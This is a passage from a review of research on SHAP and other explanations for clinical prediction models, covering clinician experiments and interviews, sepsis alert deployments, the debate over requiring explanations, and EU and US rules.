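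On average, the explanations increased participants' agreement with the model only slightly, from 70% to 73%. One participant's agreement rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some participants made less accurate estimates with explanations than without. Nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand, such as age or clinical experience, predicted who would benefit.

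Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to improve their estimates (r = −0.74 between helpfulness and the change in error). Nagendran and colleagues found no such relationship in the sepsis experiment, but they compared ratings of usefulness with adherence to advice, whereas Nicolson and colleagues compared ratings with changes in accuracy. The correlation is also uncertain because there were only ten participants, and they may have judged the explanations by how well they thought they had done.

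### From images and lists to SHAP over time

The results from images apply only partly to SHAP. A clinician can check the highlighted area of an X-ray for abnormalities, but can't check a SHAP value for creatinine against the patient in the same way, because the value also depends on the background data and the other inputs. Errors may therefore be harder to notice in a SHAP plot than in a heat map, although no experiment described here compared the two.

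Prototypes are less like SHAP because they show earlier cases for comparison instead of dividing a prediction among its inputs. The feature list in the sepsis experiment is closer to a SHAP ranking, but a full SHAP plot would also show how much each input contributed and in which direction. That extra detail might make the advice more persuasive, more confusing or easier to reject. Explanations increased trust or acceptance without improving decisions with several kinds of display, so this finding is the most likely to carry over to SHAP.

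This research has hardly tested explanations of time-series data. The doctors in the sepsis experiment could see graphs of each patient's measurements, but the feature list did not show when any measurement had mattered. The four ECG studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues come closest, but explaining an ECG that lasts seconds is a different problem from explaining an intensive care record that covers several days. *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care* compares displays of how SHAP values change over time for patients who may need a breathing tube, but it reports which display clinicians preferred, not whether any improved their decisions.

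Timelines could mislead clinicians in ways that a single list of features cannot. For example, a nurse could take the growing dots in the Danish sepsis timeline as a sign that the patient's breathing is getting worse. An experiment could measure how often this happens by showing some nurses only the predicted risk and others the risk with the timeline. It could include patients for whom the prediction is wrong.

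Monitoring systems also give advice repeatedly, so clinicians can learn from a model's earlier mistakes. Only one of the 45 studies followed decisions over time. In that study, clinicians' adherence to guidelines rose steadily over two weeks with AI support. None of the 45 gave users feedback on their performance. Whether explanations help clinicians recognise a model's mistakes sooner therefore remains largely untested.

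## Interviews and rating studies with clinicians

Researchers use interviews and rating scales to learn what clinicians find confusing or missing in an explanation. Experiments can measure whether an explanation changed a decision, but they seldom reveal this. Clinicians' answers are opinions, and in the sepsis experiment, doctors' ratings of an explanation did not match how closely they followed the advice.

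### A SHAP chart for heart failure

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype warning system. It uses a random forest and seven laboratory values to estimate the risk that a patient's heart failure will suddenly worsen. Participants saw one patient's prediction explained in three ways:

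- A SHAP bar chart showed how much each laboratory value contributed.
- A table of counterfactuals listed three altered sets of values that would lower the predicted risk.
- A rule, produced by a method called Anchors, gave two laboratory conditions that were enough for a high-risk prediction.

Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first. Ten praised how the chart presented the information, including its bars and colours, and eight said it gave a good overview.

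Seven were unsure about parts of the chart, such as its axis or units. One cardiologist said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." A brief explanation resolved this, and most then found the chart intuitive. Haas and colleagues conclude that clinicians need a practical understanding of SHAP more than a technical one. However, they did not test whether participants read the chart correctly, and few people did so in the experiment by Rago and colleagues.

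Some answers suggest that participants misread the chart. Nine responded favourably when asked what they could learn from it about the prediction's accuracy or reliability. A SHAP chart shows neither, because the software would draw the same kind of chart for a wrong prediction.

### SHAP against other displays

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, to judge predictions of whether covid-19 patients needed hospital care. Five specialised in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine. Each reviewed ten real cases with three types of explanation: SHAP, a small decision tree fitted around the patient (AraucanaXAI), and a Bayesian network, a readable model that links the inputs through probabilities.

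Clinicians preferred SHAP in 58 of the 100 reviews. The infectious disease specialists chose it 72% of the time and the emergency doctors 44%. One emergency doctor liked the decision trees because they resembled the mental flowcharts used in that specialty. Two clinicians rated each case, and none of the five pairs reached moderate agreement on how understandable or helpful the explanations were.

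This appears to be the experiment in the thesis by Orlowska, who is a co-author, so the high agreement with the model's predictions is not a second, independent finding. The paper gives reasons why that agreement may not be over-reliance. A prediction counted as "wrong" if it differed from the hospital's decision during the pandemic, which may not always have been the best one. The clinicians gave their opinions only after seeing all three explanations, so nobody knows how often they would have agreed without them.

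De Corte, Verhaeghe and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustful Machine Learning for Antimicrobial Therapy*, had seven clinicians in Ghent, Belgium, review five patients on a dashboard that predicted blood levels of the antibiotic piperacillin. The clinicians received no instructions on how to use the dashboard. Their favourite explanation was a curve showing how the prediction would change if one input changed and the others stayed the same. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP values cannot reliably show this.

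### Normal ranges and trends

A nurse in the German interviews said that the SHAP chart would be complete if it included normal ranges. Without them, the chart can mislead, because an abnormal result can get a SHAP value near zero if it is typical of the background patients. A normal range beside the bar would prevent a doctor from taking a short bar to mean that the result is normal.

Cardiologists also wanted to see change over time. One said the trend in several laboratory values mattered more than a single result. Another found a risk of 83% uninformative by itself, but would call the patient immediately if the risk had risen tenfold.

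Seven doctors and seven nurses who worked in Australian intensive care made similar requests in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026). Ten of the 14 wanted explanations to include information they could act on, such as trends in vital signs. Nine wanted the patient's history and other illnesses included, and seven wanted explanations to be short and optional.

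In a 2026 study, Xian, Mehandjiev and colleagues used a random forest to predict from six hours of intensive care readings whether a patient would need a breathing tube within the next hour. They showed three displays of the model's SHAP values to 206 clinicians recruited through Prolific, an online survey platform. According to *Explainable AI Visualisations for ICU Intubation Risk*, a trade-press summary, about 55% preferred a heat map that combined the SHAP values with the measurements, 30% preferred a force plot, in which coloured segments show what raised or lowered the prediction, and 15% preferred a bar chart.

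The heat map received the highest ratings for usefulness and ease of use, but clinicians understood it least, scoring 76% on comprehension compared with 92% for the force plot and 90% for the bar chart. The summary also gives an overall average of 78%, which is hard to reconcile with those scores. Clinicians saw the displays only briefly, so practice might narrow the gap in comprehension.

Clinicians liked a heat map much less in *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, 2026), a study of ventilator software. Four doctors and four nurses, in separate groups, discussed mock-ups that used invented data. One was a heat map of how much each input had influenced past recommendations. The doctors thought it would suit research but not daily work, and the nurses thought it would not interest nursing staff. It showed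 only importance scores, whereas the intubation heat map also showed the patient's measurements. That may explain the different reactions, although the tasks and groups also differed.

Showing more of a patient's history can make a display harder to read. *Explainable temporal graph-based CNNs for predicting hip replacement risk using EHR data* displayed patients' medical records as graphs and marked the entries that influenced the prediction. The graphs of the two longest histories received the worst feedback.

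### Factors that clinicians can act on

Both groups in the ventilator study could read a bar chart of input importance, but a doctor asked, "Which consequences should be drawn?" The nurses doubted that their colleagues would use the chart at all. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands and found similar priorities in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on a system's output, while the experts focused more on technical characteristics and performance figures.

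SHAP values alone cannot safely meet this request because they do not measure treatment effects. In the intubation model, the most influential input was the concentration of oxygen the patient was receiving. Staff can change that setting immediately, but lowering it would not reduce the patient's need for a breathing tube.

The German interviews show how easily clinicians can start to base treatment on an explanation. One cardiologist would consider the SHAP chart when choosing drug doses. Another warned that the counterfactual table, where raising haemoglobin lowered the predicted risk, might lead someone to wrongly give a blood transfusion.

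Clinicians can more safely use an explanation to decide what to check next. Twelve of the 14 Australian participants described explanations as a prompt to review the patient, to be weighed alongside other information. One senior doctor would trust such a system to list which patients to see first, but not to choose drugs or doses.

### When two explanations conflict

Rahman and colleagues also showed participants conflicting explanations of the same patient's deterioration. The scenarios came from a model that predicts deterioration up to eight hours ahead. Two members of the team, Brankovic and Cook, had previously measured how often explanation methods disagree.

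In each scenario, two methods each listed three main factors behind a correct alert. For the first patient, only one list included the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm. For the second, both lists included it but ranked it differently. The participants were largely untroubled by these differences as long as the alert was accurate. Three pointed out that different explanations could lead to the same clinical decision, and six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations.

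This attitude is reasonable if clinicians examine the patient after every alert, but it would be riskier if the explanation determined the treatment. All the alerts in the exercise were correct, but on a ward nobody knows whether an alert is correct when it arrives. A strange explanation might be the first sign of a false alarm, and the interviews did not test whether clinicians would notice it.

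Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations become less important as clinicians gain experience with a system. This is a prediction, because they interviewed each participant only once. Eleven participants had used only decision-support tools without AI, and the other three had never used a computer-based decision-support tool.

### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

Clinicians consistently prefer explanations that agree with their own reasoning. Twelve of the Australian participants linked such agreement to trust, and one doctor favoured a method because "it fits with my ground truth". Ten of the German participants said the SHAP chart matched their clinical judgement.

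Clinicians' agreement with an explanation measures its plausibility, while its faithfulness depends on what the model actually uses. Suppose a model predicts deterioration mainly from how often nurses check a patient's pulse, which they do more often when they are worried. A faithful explanation would name the frequency of the checks, but a nurse might find that odd and prefer one that named a fast pulse. That explanation would hide the model's dependence on the nurses' concern, and the hospital would have no warning that predictions might fail once a machine took over the checks.

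In the Australian interviews, a senior nurse said that length of stay added little as an explanation, since staff already know that long stays carry more risk. But if a model relies on length of stay, as the boosted trees tested by Brankovic and colleagues may have done, leaving it out would make the display more useful to the nurse but less faithful to the model.

Researchers can also make agreement more likely through the examples they choose. Before the German interviews, two experienced cardiologists checked that the patient case and its explanations were clinically plausible. This avoided wasting participants' time on a faulty example, but the interviews therefore provide little evidence of how clinicians react to unexpected SHAP explanations.

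In *Aligning deep learning and interpretable models for blood cell classification*, nine laboratory staff judged whether SHAP-based explanations for 18 images matched their own reasoning. They agreed at least somewhat 96.9% of the time. This is strong evidence that the group found the explanations plausible, but the staff could not tell from the images whether the model had used the features named.

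An explanation can also be useless if it agrees too closely with what clinicians already know. Ten of the German participants criticised the Anchors rule as too simple or obvious, and the internist said, "I already knew that." Clinicians seem to want an explanation that is familiar enough to believe but still tells them something new.

A team can handle the conflict by first testing whether the explanation is faithful to the model. If it passes, a surprising factor is a reason to investigate the model or its data. Without that test, a clinician who sees a surprising factor cannot tell whether the model or the explanation is wrong.

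### SHAP reports written by a language model

Turning SHAP values into prose is another step at which an explanation can become less faithful. Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, had a language model write a short report for the doctor from the prediction for a heartbeat and the three to five features with the largest SHAP values.

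Twelve cardiologists rated reports on normal and abnormal beats. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust, ten found the explanation of an abnormal beat clear, and nine would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. Seven thought it provided new clinical insights. The survey did not compare the reports with the prediction alone or with an ordinary SHAP chart, so it could not measure what the wording contributed.

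In one example, the classifier labelled a beat only as abnormal, and SHAP gave high values to a wide QRS complex and an inverted T wave. The report described these as strong signs of a premature ventricular contraction, an early beat that starts in the ventricles. The diagnosis is medically reasonable, but the language model added it, and a cardiologist could easily attribute it to the classifier. The wording therefore needs its own check, but none of the five survey statements covered whether the text matched the SHAP values.

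### Who took part

| Study | Participants | Recruitment or setting | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haas and colleagues | 15 heart failure clinicians | Professional networks and referrals | Individual interviews |
| *Explainable AI Visualisations for ICU Intubation Risk* | 206 clinicians | Online survey platform | Comprehension questions and ratings |
| Bergomi and colleagues | 10 hospital clinicians | Volunteers at the hospital that supplied the cases | Ratings, with two clinicians thinking aloud |
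| De Corte and colleagues | 7 hospital clinicians | Email invitation at one hospital | Dashboard and questionnaire |
| Rahman and colleagues | 14 intensive care clinicians | Collaborators and referrals | Interviews with two scenarios |
| Jung | 4 doctors and 4 nurses | One hospital; the doctors had worked on the project | Group discussions and ratings |
| Khalid and colleagues | 12 cardiologists | Hospitals and clinics | Ratings |

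Six of the 15 German participants initially misread the counterfactual table as a series of measurements over time. That is enough to justify relabeling the table, but a sample this small gives only a rough estimate of how many cardiologists would make the same mistake.

Percentages from such groups look more precise than they are. For the 11 of 12 cardiologists who reported more trust, Khalid and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of 61.5% to 99.8%. Even this interval assumes that the 12 were a random sample of cardiologists. Volunteers may be unusually interested in AI, and people who helped to develop a system may rate it more favorably. Eight of the German participants had never used AI at work, so unusual interest in AI is less likely in that group, though still possible.

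*Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* reports ratings from five clinicians, which averaged between 3.60 and 4.60 across seven questions. It appropriately calls the result hypothesis-generating and warns against treating it as evidence of clinical benefit. Even with a larger sample, a preference would not be evidence of better care. The intubation survey had about 40 times as many participants, and they preferred the display they understood least.

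## Use in hospitals, and whether explanations should be required

Clinicians who use a prediction tool every day face problems that do not arise when they are shown a mock-up in an interview, such as false alarms, extra screens and doubt about who should act on a score. Explanations can solve only some of these problems.

### A surgical risk score in Singapore

Since 2023, Singapore General Hospital has used a machine-learning tool called CARES-ML in the clinic that assesses patients before surgery. The tool runs inside the electronic health record and predicts intensive care stays of more than 24 hours and death within 30 days of an operation. *Adoption and Acceptability of a Machine Learning–Based Risk Assessment Algorithm* (Thai, 2026) reports interviews with 27 nurses and other clinicians who had used it.

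Clinicians found the score promising for ambiguous cases but of little extra value in routine ones. Its outputs were generic and added little to their own judgement. It also did not give clear directions on what to do next, so using it felt more like a procedure than part of patient care. Clinicians trusted it less because its inputs were opaque and there was little evidence at the time that it improved outcomes. They also complained about a fragmented interface, uneven training and confusion over who was responsible for responding.

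SHAP could address only part of this. If staff do not know which data the model uses, the hospital can publish one list of inputs for all patients. If they want to know why a particular patient has a risk of 8%, they need a local explanation. A nurse cannot use either to determine whether 8% is a reason to book an intensive care bed. The hospital has to set thresholds for that and name the person who responds.

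### Sepsis alerts in daily use

A teaching hospital in Philadelphia introduced an alert called Early Warning System 2.0, which used a random forest to predict severe sepsis and septic shock outside intensive care. Five months later, Ginestra and colleagues surveyed the staff responsible for each patient who triggered it (*Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning–Based Early Warning System Designed to Predict Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock*, 2019). The system issued 362 alerts over six weeks. Nurses answered the first survey for 50% of them, and doctors or advanced practitioners answered it for 30%.

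| Answer | Nurses | Other providers |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the patient had sepsis at the time of the alert | 13% | 40% |
| Found new clinical signs after the alert | 24% | 13% |
| Found the alert helpful | 42% | 16% |
| Said the alert changed the patient's management | 30% | 9% |

The groups may differ partly because of what they already knew, since an alert is less useful to a doctor who already suspects sepsis. These are also self-reports from staff who chose to answer, and the survey did not test whether an explanation would have changed their response.

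Even a fairly accurate alert produces many false alarms when the condition is rare. *Clinician perception of the effectiveness of an automated early warning system*, a conference abstract on the same alert, reports a positive likelihood ratio of 13, meaning an alert multiplies the odds of sepsis by 13. If 3% of patients develop severe sepsis, an alert raises the probability to about 29%, so roughly seven in ten alerts are false, and each of these could come with an explanation as tidy as those for the true alerts.

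Clinicians can come to trust a model without understanding it. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* describes interviews with 15 emergency physicians and rapid response nurses who used Sepsis Watch. They were unfamiliar with machine learning, and their trust depended on how accurate and useful the system had seemed in their experience. The hospital had created a new role, the Sepsis Watch nurse, and the interviews pointed to the value of staff discussing the results with one another.

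*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reached a similar conclusion from interviews with 20 clinicians at a 285-bed hospital in the United States. They used TREWS, a machine-learning system that detects sepsis and helps staff manage treatment. Their trust came from experience with the system, endorsement by experts and validation. The hospital had replaced an earlier alert with TREWS even though anyone could see why the earlier alert had fired. That alert fired whenever a patient met at least two criteria for inflammation and one for organ dysfunction.

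*Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of health professionals' views, lists opacity among the reasons for poor acceptance of algorithms, along with false positives, alert fatigue and complexity. Professionals valued predictions more when the patient's data were hard to interpret or when the alert came with specific interventions.

### Where a list of contributing factors comes from

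A hospital screen can show "contributing factors" without using SHAP. The simplest software lists every result outside its normal range, so it would list creatinine for most patients on dialysis, even if the model didn't use it. For a logistic regression, the software can calculate SHAP values directly from the coefficients, and for a neural network it can use gradients. A clinician can't tell from the list which method produced it, so the supplier should state the method.

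COMPOSER, a deep-learning sepsis model used in emergency departments in San Diego, sends nurses an alert that lists the leading features behind its score. *Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, an overview for clinicians, cites an observational study by Boussina and colleagues (2024), which found that deaths among patients with sepsis were 17% lower in relative terms after the hospitals introduced the system than before. The hospitals introduced the alert and the list of features together, so the study can't show what the list contributed.

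### Measuring the effect of an explanation on patients

TREWS has some of the strongest outcome data. Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues (2026), in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, summarise a prospective study of 6,877 patients with sepsis in five hospitals. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 18.7%. These figures imply mortality of about 14.3%, compared with 17.6% without confirmation in that time.

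The study did not randomise response times, so clinicians may have confirmed alerts sooner for patients whose sepsis was easier to recognise, or on better-staffed wards. It also compared faster and slower responses to the same system rather than comparing different displays.

Azamfirei and colleagues contrast this with a widely used commercial sepsis model. In an independent test on 38,455 hospital stays, the model's area under the curve was only 0.63. It caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Displaying the contributing factors could not have made up for predictions that weak.

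None of these studies compared the same alert with and without an explanation. A trial could do so by randomly assigning wards so that clinicians see either the score alone or the score with its SHAP values. Measuring an effect on behaviour would be feasible, since detecting a rise in prompt responses from 50% to 55%, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, would require about 1,600 alerts in each group. Detecting a fall in mortality from 14.3% to 13.3% would require nearly 19,000 patients in each group, and more if patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. Smaller trials could still measure whether explanations help clinicians dismiss false alarms, which would test the purpose of the explanations more directly.

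### The case for validation over explanation

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made the best-known case against requiring explanations in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They argue that current methods can describe how a model works in general but can't justify an individual decision to a doctor or patient.

They argue first that users conclude more from an explanation than it shows. A heat map may highlight part of a lung on an X-ray, but it does not show what the model found there. The doctor has to infer the reason, and tends to assume that the model relied on the same signs a doctor would. SHAP has a similar problem. A bar for heart rate shows how far the heart rate moved the prediction, but the doctor has to supply a clinical reason, such as infection or pain.

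An explanation is an extra calculation that can be wrong, and a doctor at the bedside has no way to check it. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore want hospitals to rely on thorough validation in many different patient groups. They still consider explanations useful for finding faults during development and for auditing a system.

Some opponents of requiring explanations compare AI with medicines. Doctors prescribe paracetamol because trials have shown that it works, although nobody fully understands how. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, set out both sides of the debate for intensive care and add that doctors are not held to the same standard of explainability. A doctor's decision to admit a patient to intensive care can depend on intuition that the doctor could not fully put into words.

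The comparison with medicines is imperfect because a tablet contains the same drug in every hospital, while a model's performance depends on local patients, equipment and record-keeping. A good result in one hospital may not carry over to another, as happened with the commercial sepsis model. If validation is to replace explanation, each hospital has to repeat it, and do so again when its patients change or its record-keeping changes.

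Validation can also be flawed. Abgrall and colleagues cite the Hypotension Prediction Index as a useful tool with no simple physiological explanation. It predicts low blood pressure during surgery from the shape of the arterial pressure wave. But Enevoldsen and Vistisen argued in 2022 that the developers' selection of data had inflated the index's accuracy. The developers had left a range of slightly low pressures out of the examples without hypotension, so almost any reading in that range pointed to hypotension. A simple comparison of the index with blood pressure alone can expose such a problem without an explanation method.

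### The case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues against using opaque models for such decisions, even with explanations. She argues that a post hoc explanation can't match the original model everywhere, because one that did would itself be the model and the original would be unnecessary. Some explanations must therefore be wrong for some patients, and the user does not know which.

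This argument applies most directly to methods that imitate the model, such as LIME. SHAP values do not imitate it, but even exact ones cannot show how the prediction would change if the patient's lactate rose. A doctor can find this out from a readable model by working through it with a higher lactate value.

Rudin also disputes the belief that readable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data whose features are meaningful. One of the examples is 2HELPS2B, a score for the risk of seizures in hospital patients having an EEG. A doctor adds up points for certain patterns in the recording and for any earlier seizure. With a score of $s$, the predicted risk is

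$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\,3-s}}$$

A score of 1 means a risk of 12%, a score of 2 means 27% and a score of 3 means 50%. The doctor can check every point against the recording. But a trained person has to find the patterns first, so the score explains only the last step.

The results from tabular data partly support Rudin. The team in Wuxi chose logistic regression after comparing it with more complex models, and the Cox model of falls improved slightly while staying readable. The circulatory failure data look less favourable, because the small decision tree did much worse than the full model. But that tree was only a baseline, and a serious attempt at a readable model might have closed much of the gap.

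Raw ECGs and long patient records are harder to use with interpretable models because someone must first turn them into meaningful features, which may lose information.

### The case for explanation

Cinà, Röber and colleagues reply to the critics in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025). They accept that current methods have faults, but argue that explanation is the main protection against losing control of these systems and that clinical validation alone can't provide that protection.

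The argument is strongest where a patient differs from those in the validation study. Validation measures how often a model is right on average, so a doctor who sees only a score for an unusual patient has little basis for deciding whether to accept it. An explanation gives the doctor something to check. If it showed the impossible blood pressure from the 2025 sepsis study, for example, the doctor could measure the patient's blood pressure again. The raw chart contains the same error, but an attribution can direct attention to that one reading among hundreds.

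Abgrall and colleagues add that doctors have to answer for decisions they make with a model and explain them to patients and families. They also suggest that explanations help doctors focus on factors they can change. That claim is too strong for SHAP, which does not measure the effect of treatment.

Explanations have also exposed faults that accuracy figures did not show. Abgrall and colleagues describe a model by Deasy and colleagues that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large set of unselected variables, and one strong predictor was a visit from a priest. DeGrave and colleagues found that models for detecting covid-19 on chest X-rays relied partly on the letter that marks the right side of the image.

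### Facts that could settle part of the dispute

Both sides can accept the example of the priest, because a developer found the problem, not a doctor at the bedside. Testing the model on other patients from the same hospital would probably not have revealed it, since priests there would still have visited the dying. Testing at a hospital with different customs might have shown a loss of accuracy, but not its cause. Explanations can help find the cause, so developers have good reason to use them alongside validation.

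The main disagreement is about bedside use, and much of it depends on whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong predictions. The experiments with heat maps and melanoma photographs favour Ghassemi and colleagues, because explanations did not protect people from wrong advice. But these experiments used images, and evidence that SHAP timelines help nurses spot false sepsis alarms would make Cinà and colleagues' case much stronger.

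Ghassemi and colleagues doubt that any current method is reliable enough to explain a prediction for an individual patient. TreeSHAP gives exact values for a tree model and a chosen payoff function, so the main doubt with trees is whether the doctor understands the result. With deep networks, the values themselves may be poor approximations.

Rudin's proposal depends on how much less accurate a readable model is than an opaque one in each task. Developers can measure the difference before deployment by putting equal effort into both models and comparing them. If the two are equally accurate, a hospital has little reason to buy the opaque one. If the opaque model would catch many more cases of sepsis, the hospital has to weigh the benefit to those patients against the advantages of a model that staff can read.

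Some doctors and patients may want reasons for a decision even if the reasons do not improve it, so evidence about whether explanations improve decisions can't fully settle whether to require them. Abgrall and colleagues cite a study in which members of the public put accuracy ahead of explanation for medical decisions such as diagnosing a stroke, but valued explanation more in criminal justice.

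### European law

Neither the European Union's data protection law nor its AI Act requires SHAP or any other form of feature attribution.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects. A hospital model usually falls outside this definition if a doctor makes the final decision. However, in the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision where lenders relied heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a hospital whose doctors routinely follow a score without making their own assessment of the patient.

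As Abgrall and colleagues note, experts disagree about how far the GDPR creates a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice partly answered this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It held that people can demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles behind an automated decision, and that a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that an organisation might tell them how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual that SHAP values do not supply.

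The AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Suppliers must provide instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limits and, where applicable, any capacity to explain its output. Article 14, on human oversight, mentions interpretation tools as an example of what can help the people overseeing the system. Abgrall and colleagues read the Act as requiring documentation and information, not explanation methods.

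As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this until 2 August 2028 at the latest.

Article 86 comes closer to requiring reasons for individual decisions, because it entitles people to a clear account of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. But it applies to a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency triage and eligibility for public healthcare. It does not cover a sepsis alert that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Even where the article applies, a hospital could comply without giving each input a number.

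### United States rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision support software as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts software that meets four conditions, including that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The FDA's guidance on the exemption, revised in January 2026, covers information such as the intended patients, the inputs, the logic of the algorithm and the results of validation. A supplier could add SHAP values, but they would provide only a small part of this information.

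The exemption also does not cover software that analyses medical images or signals, so a network that reads ECGs is a device however well its predictions are explained. The supplier of a model that fails the review condition can still seek FDA authorisation.

A separate set of rules covers electronic health records. ONC (2024), the federal office for health information technology, revised its requirements for decision support in the HTI-1 rule. The rule required suppliers of certified software to give users access to details, called source attributes, about each predictive tool. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the tool's developer and funding, its output, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of its training and test data. Suppliers also had to let users see whether the tool used specific demographic data or social determinants of health.

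These details describe the tool and are the same for every patient. A source attribute might list age as an input to a sepsis model, but it would not show how much age raised one patient's score. SHAP could show that, but not who funded the model or which patients' data it was trained on.

ONC has withdrawn the requirement. Its new rule, HTI-5, ends the requirement to display source attributes for predictive tools and the suppliers' duty to manage the tools' risks, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). GAO's official review of the rule, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives its main effective date as 28 December 2026, so the old requirement still applies in early December.

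Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the change, reports that there were 31 source attributes. Among other reasons for dropping them, ONC said that clinicians rarely opened them during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers were the hospital teams who buy tools and check their safety, not clinicians at the bedside.

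That objection is persuasive, because the committee that chose an alert needs to read about its training data even if a nurse responding to it has no time to. From 28 December, a hospital that wants this information will have to require it in its contract with the supplier. The hospital could also ask in that contract how the software calculates any contributing factors it displays.
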